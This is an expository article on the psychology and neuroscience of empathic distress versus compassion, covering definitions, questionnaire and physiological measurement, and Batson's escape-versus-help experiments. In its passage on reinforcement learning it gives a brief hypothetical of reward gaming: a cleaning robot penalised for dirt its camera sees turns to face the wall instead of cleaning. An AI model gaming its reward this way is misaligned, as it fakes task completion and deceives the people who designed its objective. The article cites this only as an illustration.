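# Empathic Distress and Compassion as Distinct Responses to Suffering

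## Two ways of responding to another's suffering

Empathic distress and compassion are two emotional responses to another person's suffering. An onlooker in empathic distress feels bad and wants that feeling to stop, whereas a compassionate onlooker feels warm concern and wants the other person's suffering to stop. Psychologists began to separate the two in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly to find out why people help strangers, and neuroscientists began studying the distinction in the 2000s. It is relevant to burnout in hospitals and, more recently, to the design of artificial agents, whose builders have to decide what to reward them for.

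Suppose a nurse has to change the dressings of a badly burned boy, who screams whenever she touches him. Her stomach tightens and she feels some of his pain. She may become so upset that she can think only of getting away. She then rushes the work, avoids looking at him, and hands over to a colleague at the first excuse. Or she may keep her attention on the boy and feel tender toward him. She then slows down, talks to him, asks the doctor for more pain relief, and sits with him afterwards.

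Real nurses have described parts of this illustrative scene. For *Understanding the Boundaries of Empathy*, Aydın, Ertunç Soycan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 nurses in Türkiye who care for children with cancer. Many described their first years as overwhelming; one with 14 years' experience recalled that in the beginning "I just froze." With time they learned to manage their feelings and respond more steadily. Aydın and colleagues caution that a nurse who looks calm may have learned to regulate her emotions, or may have distanced herself from the children to protect herself. A nurse's behavior at the bedside does not show which emotion she feels. She may also stay in the room, however distressed she is, to keep her job.

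### What each response consists of

Empathic distress and compassion differ in what the person feels, whom the feeling is about, what it makes the person want to do, and what would satisfy that want.

| | What the person feels | Whom it is about | What it makes one want | What would satisfy the want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (affect sharing) | Something like the other's feeling, pleasant or painful | The other, whom one knows to be the source | Nothing definite | Nothing definite |
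| Empathic distress | Alarm, worry, upset | Oneself | To end one's own discomfort | One's own relief, whether the other recovers or one gets away |
| Compassion | Warmth, tenderness, concern, often some sorrow | The sufferer | To relieve the other's suffering | The other's relief, whoever brings it about |

The row for empathy follows a definition that the neuroscientist Tania Singer and the philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont proposed in 2006. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (Singer, 2025) restates it in four conditions. A person empathizes when she is in an emotional state, the state resembles another person's, it arose from observing or imagining that person, and she knows that the other person is its source. Psychologists call the last condition the self-other distinction. The definition does not mention helping. Claus Lamm, a psychologist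 at the University of Vienna, likewise said at a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Unraveling the Neurobiology of Empathy and Compassion* (2025) that empathy is not inherently moral and does not automatically lead anyone to help.

It is hard to tell whom the nurse's feeling is about, because she is reacting to the boy's pain in both versions of the scene. In *What is Sympathy*, Malbois (2022) distinguishes the object of an emotion, which is what it is directed at, from its focus, which is the person or thing whose welfare makes the object matter. In one of her examples, Sirius fears that his ex-partner will get hurt while wingsuit flying, because he needs someone to look after the children next weekend. The accident would happen to his ex-partner, but the focus of his fear is his own plans. In another, Eloise is on a business trip and worries for her children's sake that her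 plane will crash. She would be the one injured, but the focus of her worry is her children. By this test, the compassionate nurse responds to the screaming out of concern for the boy, whereas the overwhelmed nurse responds to it as something happening to her.

The last column of the table matters most for what people do next. In *Distress and empathy*, Batson, Fultz and Schoenrade (1987) argued that distress produces a motive to reduce one's own unpleasant arousal, while compassion seems to produce a motive whose ultimate goal is to reduce the other person's need. An ultimate goal is one that a person wants for its own sake. The distressed nurse might well fetch morphine to stop the boy's screaming, but closing the door would relieve her equally. Closing the door would not satisfy the compassionate nurse, but she would have what she wanted if the boy's mother came in and calmed him, even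 if she had done nothing herself.

Daniel Batson, the social psychologist who led much of the research on helping, thinks compassion does not have to start from shared pain. In an exchange printed with the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he pointed to the concern people feel for an unconscious accident victim, who has no pain to share at that moment. The primatologist Frans de Waal disagreed with his general approach. De Waal held that the other's situation becomes partly one's own, so empathy is almost always about both oneself and the other, and the line between the two is a secondary issue. Batson replied that they were using one word for two phenomena, feeling *as* another feels and feeling *for* another. Batson's example seems to show that the second can occur without the first, but not how often it does, and de Waal may still be right about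 the usual case.

### Contagion, and merely understanding

Emotional contagion is simpler than any of these. A person in a panicking crowd starts to panic, and a newborn cries because another newborn is crying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, people in this state experience the emotion primarily as their own and may not notice that it came from someone else. *Empathy and compassion* (Singer and Klimecki-Lenz, 2014) treats contagion, which babies already show, as a precursor of empathy.

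Empathic distress can look like contagion in an adult, and researchers disagree about how close the two are. Singer defines empathic distress as the result of empathy so intense that the self-other distinction blurs and the other's suffering becomes one's own burden. Batson's definition doesn't require blurring. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* (2007) doesn't require it either, and defines distress as an aversive, self-oriented state that need not match what the other person feels. By this definition, the nurse could be distressed if she panicked while the boy was in pain but not panicking, even if she knew perfectly well that the burns were his. The wider definition is the better one to start from because it lets researchers test the role of blurring, which Singer's definition assumes.

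Mentalizing, also called theory of mind, is the separate ability to work out what another person believes, wants or feels. Batson gives the examples of a chess player and a negotiator who imagine an opponent's point of view in order to beat him. Singer reports that people with psychopathy typically understand others' minds well enough but are less inclined to share their feelings. Her group also designed a task that measures both abilities in the same person, and found no significant correlation between them. Someone who knows that the boy is in agony may therefore respond with empathy, distress, compassion or indifference.

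### Why the words differ

The same word can have opposite meanings in this literature. The English word "empathy" dates from 1909, when the psychologist Edward Titchener coined it to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into." In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Adam Smith used "sympathy" for roughly what psychologists now call empathy. Most psychologists now use "sympathy" to mean concern for another person. The nurses in Türkiye used "sympathy" for the risky, over-involved state and "empathy" for the professional one.

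The meaning of "empathy" has also varied. When Batson, Fultz and Schoenrade contrasted "distress" with "empathy" in 1987, their examples of empathy were feeling sympathetic, compassionate, tender and softhearted, all of which describe compassion. Batson later switched to "empathic concern." "Empathic distress" is ambiguous too, because the developmental psychologist Martin Hoffman uses it for sharing another's negative emotion, a state that can give rise to concern and need not be self-focused. Klimecki and Singer (2015), in *Compassion*, gave Mark Davis, who created a widely used empathy questionnaire, as an example of someone who writes "empathic distress." But two years later, in *The Compassionate Brain*, Klimecki and Singer (2017) credited Davis with "personal distress" and cited a 1976 paper by Sagi and Hoffman for "empathic distress."

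Part of the reason is that each group was asking a different question. Philosophers of art wanted to know how a viewer can feel life in an object, and Titchener's word "empathy" comes from that debate. Researchers who studied helping needed a name for whatever might make help unselfish. "Compassion" became more common among neuroscientists when some of them began working with meditators, who deliberately train it. Other researchers prefer to use "empathy" as an umbrella term. Decety (2025), in *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making*, divides it into emotional contagion, empathic concern and perspective taking, which makes compassion a part of empathy rather than an alternative to it.

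From here on, "empathy" means only affect sharing. "Empathic distress" covers what many psychologists call personal distress, and "compassion" covers both empathic concern and sympathy in its modern sense. This usage blurs some differences between compassion and sympathy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "compassion" for serious misfortunes, while one may sympathize over a paper cut. Malbois also counts happiness for a friend's success as sympathy, though it is not usually called compassion.

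### From helping experiments to brain scans

The modern distinction grew out of an argument about whether helping is selfish. As EBSCO's *Altruism, cooperation, and empathy* summarizes their theory, Jane Allyn Piliavin and her colleagues proposed that seeing someone in need in an emergency produces unpleasant bodily arousal in the bystander, and that helping is one way to end it. If this were the only motive, all such help would serve the helper. Batson and his colleagues replied that the arousal theory describes only one of two emotions. They reviewed evidence that feeling alarmed, upset and troubled differs from feeling moved, tender and warm, and they set up experiments in which a bystander could escape the sight of suffering without helping.

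Brain imaging studies examined empathy before compassion. In 2004 Singer and colleagues scanned volunteers while they received painful stimuli to the hand, and again while they only knew that another person nearby was receiving them. The anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex responded in both situations, while the regions that register the bodily sensation of pain responded only to the volunteer's own pain. Imaging studies of compassion came later, first with experienced meditators such as the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard, and then with beginners who received training.

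Most of this work uses functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood flow and oxygen rather than the firing of nerve cells. These changes follow neural activity by several seconds. Each point in the image averages over hundreds of thousands of cells, and the colored patches in a published figure usually mark places where the signal was stronger in one condition than in another. A patch shows that a region was involved in whatever differed between the conditions, but researchers cannot identify the feeling from it, because the same region takes part in many feelings. The anterior insula, for instance, also responds to disgust and to unfair treatment.

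"Reward" has two meanings here. Neuroscientists call some parts of the brain, including the ventral striatum and the medial orbitofrontal cortex, reward regions because they respond when people get things such as food or money. In reinforcement learning, a way of training artificial agents by trial and error, a reward is a number the agent receives after it acts. The reward function is the rule that turns each situation and action into that number. The agent learns to maximize the total reward it can expect over time, written as the expected value of the sum of γ<sup>*t*</sup>*r*<sub>*t*</sub>, where *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward at time step *t* and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The choice of rule can matter a great deal. For example, a cleaning robot that loses a point for every second its camera registers dirt can stop the loss by turning to face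 the wall instead of cleaning the floor. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes holds that the human brain also has an innate reward function, located in what he calls the Steering Subsystem.

### The claim in three parts

By the 2010s Klimecki and Singer had combined the two lines of research in a single diagram, in which empathy for suffering leads to either compassion or empathic distress. The diagram describes compassion as an emotion related to the other person and links it to good health, motivation to help, and positive feelings such as love. It describes empathic distress as an emotion related to oneself and links it to poor health, burnout, withdrawal, and negative feelings such as stress. Klimecki and Singer add, based on their scanning studies, that empathy and compassion rely on different brain circuits.

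The distinction between empathic distress and compassion combines three claims: that they feel different, that they use different brain systems, and that they cause different behavior, with distress leading to withdrawal and compassion leading to help. The evidence for these claims comes from different kinds of study.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. Two feelings that people can tell apart might come from different patterns of activity in the same brain regions, which an ordinary scan would not distinguish. Distress and compassion might feel different but lead to the same act. Decety notes that a distressed person may withdraw but may also help, only to feel better, and a bystander who cannot leave has a strong reason to help. Meditation training might change how the brain responds to films of suffering without making people more willing to give up a seat to someone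 on crutches. The two responses might even lead people to act differently although people describe them in similar words.

Most people would agree without an experiment that empathic distress and compassion feel different, but the difference is not simple to show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a funeral for a friend's child. A mourner may catch the sadness in the room, imagine what the parents feel, be sorry for them, and be upset at having to attend, all within the same hour. If the two responses usually occur together, a questionnaire has to distinguish them in people who are feeling both.

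## Measuring compassion separately from distress

Most researchers studying how people respond to suffering ask them how they usually react or how they feel at that moment. A smaller number record heart activity, skin responses or facial expressions. Neither self-reports nor these recordings directly measure what people want.

### The Interpersonal Reactivity Index

Mark Davis published his empathy questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, in the early 1980s. It contains 28 statements, and people mark on a five-point scale how well each one describes them. The statements are divided equally among four scales. Davis intended the empathic concern scale to measure compassion and the personal distress scale to measure empathic distress. The other two cover perspective taking and fantasy, which is the tendency to get caught up in the feelings of fictional characters.

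Eckerd College's *Interpersonal Reactivity Index* measures concern and distress on separate seven-item scales. A typical concern item is "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me." A typical distress item is "Being in a tense emotional situation scares me." The researcher reverses the answers to negatively worded items and adds up the answers on each scale, so if answers run from 0 to 4, each scale runs from 0 to 28. Some researchers also add all four of the index's scales into one empathy score, but that total is hard to interpret because greater distress also raises it.

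People completing the questionnaire have to sum up years of their own behavior in a few minutes. Depow and Inzlicht (2025) point out in *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* that the questionnaire also has no scale for affect sharing. A high distress score therefore doesn't show whether someone shares other people's pain or is just easily frightened.

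### Adjective lists and ratings on the spot

Batson needed to know what people felt during an experiment, so he used lists of adjectives. A participant might hear a tape about Katie Banks, a young woman who has lost her parents and has to look after her younger siblings. She then rates how strongly she feels each adjective at that moment. Fabi, Weber and Leuthold (2019), in *Empathic concern and personal distress depend on situational but not dispositional factors*, give the usual sets. Warm, tender, moved, compassionate, sympathetic and soft-hearted count toward compassion. Alarmed, upset, worried, disturbed, distressed, troubled, perturbed and grieved count toward distress. Researchers typically scatter these words among unrelated ones and average the ratings for each set, according to McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*

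The lists are weak because their adjectives do not show on whose behalf a person feels the emotion. The nurse may be upset for the burned boy or upset at having to hear him. Cameron and Payne had participants report continuously for 60 seconds how upset they felt *on behalf of* a suffering person. McAuliffe and colleagues used these data and counted the answers as compassion, although "upset" by itself is one of Batson's distress words.

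Other researchers ask a direct question after each picture or film clip. This captures changes from one scene to the next, but the result depends heavily on the question. In *Volitional Modulation of the Left DLPFC Neural Activity*, participants in a brain scanner rated how painful a situation was for the people in it and how unpleasant it was for themselves to watch. The two ratings correlated at .77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step and 0 that neither helped to predict the other. Neither question measured compassion. The researchers treated the pain rating as a response oriented to the other person, but someone can judge that a burn is very painful without caring about the patient.

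### Heart rate, skin and face

Young children can't fill in adjective lists reliably, and adults may not answer honestly. The developmental psychologist Nancy Eisenberg and her colleagues therefore looked for bodily signs of compassion and distress while people watched films of others in trouble. They reasoned that the heart slows when a person turns her attention outward and speeds up when she is anxious, so they expected it to slow with compassion and speed up with distress. They also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats and indicates arousal, because they expected arousal to be stronger in distress.

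Facial expressions provide a third kind of evidence. *Moderate similarity leads to empathic concern* treats raised inner corners of the eyebrows, which are part of a sad expression, as a sign of compassion, and an expression of disgust as a sign of distress. It cites Eisenberg's work for the link between the sad expression and helping. But disgust is a doubtful marker of distress in a hospital, where a nurse may well find a wound revolting and still feel tender toward the patient.

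Heart rate has a similar problem. In *Diagnosing callous-unemotional personality traits by heart rate orienting responses*, 60 people looked at neutral pictures, pictures of people in distress and threatening pictures. Their hearts slowed more for distress than for neutral pictures (by 0.96 against 0.54 on average), as Eisenberg's reasoning predicts. But they slowed most for the threatening pictures (by 1.14), which rarely evoke compassion. Slowing seems to show that a person is paying attention to something important, which happens in both compassion and fear. Skin conductance is no more specific, since anger and excitement raise it too.

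### Usual tendencies and passing feelings

The Interpersonal Reactivity Index measures traits, whereas adjective ratings and bodily signs measure momentary states. *(State) empathy* (Heyers, Schrödter and colleagues, 2025) defines trait empathy as a person's overall capacity and state empathy as the expression of that capacity in a given situation. The same distinction applies to compassion and distress, and ignoring it can lead to wrong conclusions about whether the two are related.

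Suppose four people each watch two scenes, a mild one in which a man stubs his toe and a severe one in which a child is badly burned. After each scene, they rate their compassion and their distress, each from 1 to 7. These ratings are invented.

| | Mild scene: compassion | Mild scene: distress | Severe scene: compassion | Severe scene: distress | Average compassion | Average distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
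| Ana | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Carla | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Dev | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each person's average ratings represent their traits. Ana and Ben are both compassionate, but only one of them is easily distressed. Carla and Dev are less compassionate, but they differ in the same way. Across the four people, the correlation between average compassion and average distress is 0. Yet everyone's compassion and distress both rise by two points when the scene gets worse, so the two are perfectly correlated within each person. Pooling all eight pairs of ratings gives a correlation of .5.

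How warm and how anxious a person generally is may depend on separate parts of her temperament, but a burned child gives her strong reason to feel both tenderness and alarm. So a zero correlation between trait scales for compassion and distress does not show that a compassionate person feels no distress at the bedside.

Momentary ratings of compassion and distress rise together. Fabi and colleagues showed 58 students photographs of people described as, for example, a stranger whose mother has just died or a colleague with violent chest pain. After every six photographs, the students rated three compassion adjectives and three distress adjectives from 1 to 8. The two scores correlated at .78. The scenes probably don't fully explain this correlation, because students who had arrived in a worse mood gave higher ratings for both, and some people may prefer high numbers.

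The two sets of adjectives seem to measure more than one general feeling of being affected, even though their ratings correlated at .78. After subtracting each student's ratings for neutral pictures, Fabi and colleagues found in the same experiment that compassion exceeded distress by 1.44 points for bereaved people, while distress exceeded compassion by 0.65 points for people with chest pain. If the adjectives had measured only one feeling, the gap should not have changed direction with the kind of suffering. The difference between the two scores may therefore be more informative than either score alone.

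### Evidence from validation studies

One way researchers check whether a questionnaire measures separate things is factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike. If the Interpersonal Reactivity Index works as Davis intended, its items should fall into four groups. Gaggero, Brunellière and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the French Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI)*, gave three French translations to the same 339 people, two months apart. The four groups fitted the answers acceptably in all three, with a comparative fit index of .94 or .95 (1 is perfect and .90 is a common minimum).

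The same people also filled in other questionnaires. Their compassion scores correlated between .55 and .57 with the Empathy Quotient, a separate measure of empathy, and hardly at all with anxiety. Their distress scores correlated between .46 and .52 with general anxiety and hardly at all with the Empathy Quotient. The two scales therefore measure different things, at least among French speakers. However, most of the sample were women, and about half of those who started dropped out before the end.

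The structure has fitted less well in Asian samples. In *How does dispositional mindfulness foster prosocial behavior?*, a 22-item version reached a fit index of only .67 across Chinese and Indonesian participants. In *Cognitive and existential-motivational pathways from empathy to prosocial behavior*, the four-group model also fitted relatively poorly among Chinese university students. The internal consistency of all 22 items together was .94 in that sample, which implies an average correlation of roughly .4 across all pairs of items, both within and between scales. Students who described themselves as tender therefore also tended to describe themselves as easily upset.

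Even in Western samples, the two trait scales are not always independent. FeldmanHall and colleagues found a correlation of −.03, but they had only 17 participants, too few to rule out a correlation of .4. *Self-oriented affective empathy is associated with increased negative affect* reported a correlation of .33 among 259 participants, and measurement error probably lowered even that figure. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities, here .63 and .65, which gives .33/√(.63 × .65) ≈ .52. It is therefore safer to describe trait compassion and trait distress as distinguishable than as unrelated.

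A trait scale should also predict what people feel when they meet someone in need. Depow and Inzlicht tested this outside the laboratory with 246 American adults, whose phones prompted them seven times a day for a week. Participants reported whether they had had a chance to empathize in the previous 15 minutes and, if so, how distressed they had been. Those who said they had empathized also rated their compassion. The empathic concern scale correlated at .37 with daily compassion, which is at the top of the range of .21 to .37 typically found between single reports and the matching trait in personality research. The personal distress scale correlated at only .12 with daily distress, which was not statistically significant.

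Fabi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which trait compassion, measured with the empathic concern scale, correlated modestly with momentary compassion (.26 to .35). In one of those experiments, trait compassion also correlated with momentary distress (.24). In their own experiment, neither trait scale improved the prediction of momentary feelings, and they concluded that the situation matters and disposition does not. That conclusion goes too far, because a study of 58 people, like theirs, would fail to detect a true correlation of .3 more than a third of the time. Depow and Inzlicht's much larger sample suggests that the compassion scale works moderately well and that the distress scale is weak.

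### Does the distress scale measure distress at suffering?

The most likely reason for the weakness is the content of the items. Of the four distress items that UC San Diego lists in a brief form of the questionnaire, three are about emergencies and only one mentions another person. Someone who loses control when the kitchen catches fire would score high even if other people's grief did not upset her. The scale's correlation with general anxiety fits this explanation, as do the results in *Assessing the psychological factors associated with vaccine hesitancy*, where general distress correlated at .50 with personal distress but only .15 with empathic concern.

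Defenders of the scale can reply that some overlap with anxiety is expected, because distress at suffering is partly anxiety. Gaggero and colleagues add that a correlation of about .5 is consistent with the two being different things. The scale also does better in the situations its items describe. In the four experiments reported in *Personal distress and the influence of bystanders on responding to an emergency*, people with high trait distress were slower to prepare to act in an emergency when other bystanders were present, but responded faster when there were no other bystanders.

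This reply is fair but limited. Most encounters with other people's feelings are not emergencies, and Depow and Inzlicht note that people report about three times as many chances to empathize with positive emotions as with negative ones. Whether the other person's emotion was positive or negative explained 27% of the variation in daily distress, while all their trait measures together explained only 7%. An ordinary week includes few situations in which a scale about composure under pressure could predict distress. Still, a different scale, about catching other people's negative emotions, predicted daily distress at .25, so better items can help. Until researchers use them more widely, a study that finds no link between personal distress scores and helping is weak evidence about how distress at suffering affects helping.

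### Flattering answers and disagreement with other measures

Self-reports of compassion have the opposite weakness, because most people would like to be kind. Gaggero and colleagues found skewed answers in all three translations to an item about feeling little pity for someone who is treated unfairly, and they suspect that people avoid admitting to it. McAuliffe and colleagues had earlier told some participants in an experiment to stay objective and detached from a person in need. These participants still rated their compassion at 5.07 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.67 for participants given no instructions. Detachment may be hard, or few people may be willing to tell an experimenter that they felt nothing.

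Self-flattery matters less when researchers compare groups. If everyone exaggerates by about a point, the difference between two groups is still correct, even though neither average is accurate. Researchers can also check self-reports against other people's ratings. In *Reward and empathy in the treating clinician*, patients rated how empathic their physicians were. The ratings correlated at .60 with the physicians' own reports of compassion and not at all with their reports of distress. The group was small, but patients would presumably not have given high ratings to physicians who only claimed to care.

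Self-reports often disagree with other measures. According to *Development and validation of the affective and cognitive measure of empathy (ACME)*, existing empathy questionnaires together predict only about 1% of the variation in aggressive behavior, a correlation of about .1. In a 2026 trial by Dressel and colleagues, lonelier people reported less empathy but showed no clear difference in their neural responses to another person's pain. In *Hedione Reduces Subjective Vicarious Stress*, 37 people watched someone else go through a stressful test. Their distress ratings correlated at .39 with how stressed they said they felt, but neither distress nor compassion was related to their levels of cortisol or of alpha-amylase, an enzyme in saliva that rises under stress.

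Disagreement between measures doesn't by itself show which one is wrong. McAuliffe and colleagues argue for self-report because reports of current feelings often predict behavior better than bodily measures do. They also note that bodily measures mostly reflect how aroused a person is and whether the feeling is pleasant, which isn't enough to distinguish compassion from distress. In the hormone study, for example, participants who smelled Hedione, a jasmine-like scent, reported much less distress than the others, but their compassion did not differ significantly. Hormone levels alone could not have revealed that pattern. A weak correlation with aggression doesn't invalidate a compassion scale, because people who never hit anyone don't necessarily comfort the sick.

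However, McAuliffe and colleagues' defense applies best to momentary ratings. On a trait questionnaire, people describe themselves in general, so their answers are less closely tied to any particular act.

### From moods to motives

Compassion is supposed to make people want the sufferer's relief for its own sake. Even an honest and accurate rating of tenderness wouldn't show that someone has this motive, because it only describes their mood.

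Fabi and colleagues tested whether compassion prepares people to approach and distress prepares them to withdraw. One second after each photograph appeared, a tone signaled the student to push a lever away or pull it closer, which made the picture shrink or grow. Students were expected to pull faster for photographs of bereaved people and push faster for photographs of people with chest pain, but the direction of the movement made no difference. They responded slightly faster when they felt more of either emotion, by about 8 or 9 milliseconds per point, so the task apparently measured arousal. Moving a lever may be too different from walking up to someone to test these motives.

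For *The Varieties of Self-Reported Empathic Tendencies*, Murphy (2019) wrote new questionnaire items and tested them on samples of 712 and 335 adults. He concluded that earlier research had neglected whether people approach or avoid those who suffer. To illustrate the difference, he imagines a doctoral candidate who starts to panic while defending a dissertation. One colleague feels slightly anxious, then gives the candidate calm, encouraging looks. Another begins to panic too, looks away and quietly leaves the room.

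Approaching the sufferer is not enough to show compassion, though, because the second colleague might have stayed and helped the speaker only to end his own discomfort. To separate the motives, a researcher has to give the onlooker an easy way to end her own discomfort that leaves the sufferer no better off, as closing the door would for the nurse. It would also help to record how she reacts to news that someone else relieved the sufferer after she left, which should matter much more to a compassionate onlooker than to a distressed one.

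## Experiments that let people help or leave

Batson gave participants in his experiments a way to leave so that he could test his empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that compassion (he called it "empathy") produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to relieve the sufferer. The opposing view, universal egoism, holds that people only ever help others as a means to benefit themselves.

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, explain the method with a story about two colleagues. Suzie is unusually attentive to Frank one morning, and he wonders whether she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert. He can't tell, because either motive would explain her behavior while she needs him to get to the concert. Then she finds two concert tickets from her father in her mail, walks coolly past Frank and invites John, which fits only the second motive.

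Some philosophers thought no experiment could settle whether altruism exists. They argued that people are pleased when they get what they want, so even an apparent altruist must be after pleasure. Batson and Shaw reply that pleasure can follow from reaching a goal without being the goal. They also deny that altruism requires sacrifice, since a comforting hug may be altruistic even if it involves none. Sacrifice can also have a selfish motive, as when a martyr hopes for glory.

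### What an easy exit should change

Looking away is often easier than helping, so the chance to leave should appeal to people who want to end their own discomfort but not to those who want to relieve the victim. Batson therefore varied how much compassion people felt and whether they would have to keep watching if they refused to help. He assumed that people who felt little compassion would act mainly to reduce their own discomfort.

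| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Little compassion | Little help, on both views | Much help, on both views |
| Strong compassion | Little help if people want to end their own discomfort; much help if they want to relieve the victim | Much help, on both views |

Only the combination of strong compassion and easy escape separates the two views.

### The Elaine experiments

Batson and colleagues reported the first two experiments of this kind in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981). In the first, 44 female students each watched a videotape made to look like a live video link. It showed an actress playing Elaine, another student who received electric shocks at random intervals while doing a memory task.

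Before the task began, each participant read a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Half the participants saw answers that closely matched their own, which Batson expected to increase their compassion, and the other half saw very different answers. The experimenters also told half of each group that they would watch only the first two of up to ten trials (easy escape), and told the rest that they would watch all of them (difficult escape).

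Elaine visibly suffered from the start. After the second trial she told the assistant that as a child she had been thrown from a horse onto an electric fence, and that shocks had upset her ever since. She was willing to continue, but the assistant suggested that the observer might trade places with her. The experimenter then asked the participant whether she would take the remaining shocks herself. If she refused, she could leave in the easy condition but had to watch the other eight trials in the difficult one.

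Similar interests may affect more than compassion, so the second experiment used a different method. All 48 participants read that Elaine was moderately similar to them and took a pill that had no effect. The experimenters told some that the pill would make them feel warm and sensitive, and others that it would make them uneasy. Presumably, participants who expected warmth would attribute their tenderness to the pill and see distress as their real reaction to Elaine, while those who expected unease would attribute their distress to the pill and see tenderness as their real reaction.

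| Who agreed to trade places | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: Elaine dissimilar | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Experiment 1: Elaine similar | 10 of 11 (91%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Experiment 2: distress seen as the reaction to Elaine | 4 of 12 (33%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Experiment 2: compassion seen as the reaction to Elaine | 10 of 12 (83%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |

In both experiments, an easy exit greatly reduced helping only among participants who were meant to feel little compassion or mostly distress. Across the two experiments, 20 of the 23 participants in the compassionate groups helped when leaving was easy, compared with 6 of 23 in the other groups. When leaving was difficult, 16 of 23 helped in each set of groups.

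The groups were tiny, and small experiments often miss real differences. That matters here because the hypothesis implies that being able to leave makes *no* difference to whether compassionate people help. But compassionate participants helped somewhat more often when they could leave, so the experiments are unlikely to have missed a drop as large as the one in the other groups. According to In-Mind's *Altruism*, more than half a dozen experiments have now used the same logic, with consistent results.

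### Distress and compassion as separate motives

In later experiments, published in 1983, Batson's group sorted participants by the feelings they reported on lists of adjectives. When leaving was easy, those who felt mainly compassion agreed to take more of the shocks than those who felt mainly distress. When leaving was difficult, the distressed participants helped more, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. A distressed person who can't get away may therefore help the victim a great deal. However, people who report different feelings may also differ in other ways, so these results are weaker evidence about causes than those from the pill experiment.

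The 1983 paper also reported that when the shocks were severe, participants who felt mainly compassion behaved more like distressed ones, and many left if they could. The greater pain of helping doesn't explain this alone, since it should discourage an altruist whether or not she has to keep watching. The participants' fear for themselves had apparently displaced their concern for the victim.

Batson, Fultz and Schoenrade reviewed these findings in *Distress and empathy* (1987). The psychologist Clark Hull and his followers had explained behavior as a way to reduce unpleasant tension. If they were right, compassion should have the same effect as distress, because feeling sorry for someone is also unpleasant. William McDougall had earlier proposed that different emotions bring different motives. Batson and his coauthors sided with McDougall, arguing that Hull's account fits distress but not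 compassion, and that compassion's motive "may" be altruistic. They were right to be cautious, because the option to leave had removed only one of the ways in which helping might benefit the helper.

### What people take with them when they leave

The 1981 experiments can't rule out the possibility that compassionate participants helped Elaine because they expected the memory of her to trouble them if they left. Researchers later varied how easily participants expected to put the victim out of their minds, and compassionate participants still helped when they expected this to be easy. Their result makes this explanation less likely, though experimenters can't be sure what people expect to remember.

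Participants may also have worried about what others would think. Archer and colleagues (1981) argued that compassion increases helping only when people expect others to disapprove if they refuse. This is a serious objection to the Elaine experiments, where participants had to refuse the experimenter to her face. Jim Fultz, Batson and others tested it by asking students to spend time with a lonely young woman. Some believed that she and the experimenter would know if they refused, while others believed that nobody would. In both studies, compassion was still linked to helping among students who believed nobody would know.

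Guilt is harder to remove, because people can blame themselves in private, so Batson's group gave some participants a good excuse not to help. In one experiment reviewed by Batson and Shaw, students saw how seven others had responded to a request to pledge time to a young woman in need, then decided whether to pledge their own. Students who felt little compassion helped less when five of the seven had refused than when only two had. Students who felt strong compassion helped about as much in both cases.

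In another experiment, participants could volunteer to take someone's shocks, but only if they passed a test. The experimenters told some that most students passed, and others that most failed. Someone who only wants to avoid blame should prefer the hard test, because she can volunteer, make little effort and fail without being blamed. Participants with little compassion scored worse when the standard was hard, whereas those with strong compassion scored better. A wish to avoid guilt doesn't easily explain why the more compassionate participants would try harder.

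### Praise, shared joy and relief from sadness

People may also help to get a reward, such as praise or pride. Only the person who helps can earn it, so she should be disappointed if someone else solves the problem first. Batson's group led participants to expect that they could spare another person shocks without giving anything up, then told some of them that they would not get the chance. Some also learned that the shocks had been canceled by chance. Compassionate participants' mood improved more when the victim was safe, whether or not they had helped. The nurse who is content when the boy's mother calms him would react the same way.

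The result doesn't rule out a subtler reward, the pleasure of sharing the victim's relief, which people can feel no matter who helps. Kyle Smith and colleagues proposed in 1989 that compassionate people help for this pleasure. If so, they should lose interest in helping when they won't learn the outcome. When Smith's group compared participants by experimental condition, compassion increased helping whether or not participants would learn the outcome. But a check on the experiment had failed, so they regrouped participants by the feelings they reported. In that analysis, compassion increased helping only when participants would learn the outcome. Batson and Shaw think little can be concluded from either analysis.

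Batson's group had participants listen to an interview with a person in need, then choose whether to hear from her again later or hear from someone else. Supposed experts put the chance that her situation would improve substantially by then at 20%, 50% or 80%. People who want to share in her joy should choose her more often as the odds improve. In two experiments, compassionate participants chose her more often than the others, but their interest did not rise steadily with the odds. The experiments measured whether people wanted news of her, not whether they helped her, so they provide only indirect evidence about why people help.

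Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist at Arizona State University, defended the most persistent of these explanations. He argued that feeling compassion also makes people sad, and that they help to cheer themselves up. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1987, some participants believed that a pill would keep their mood from changing for a while, even if they helped. Compassionate participants who believed this helped less. Batson and Shaw object that the procedure may have distracted people from the victim and so weakened their compassion. A group led by David Schroeder did not find the effect.

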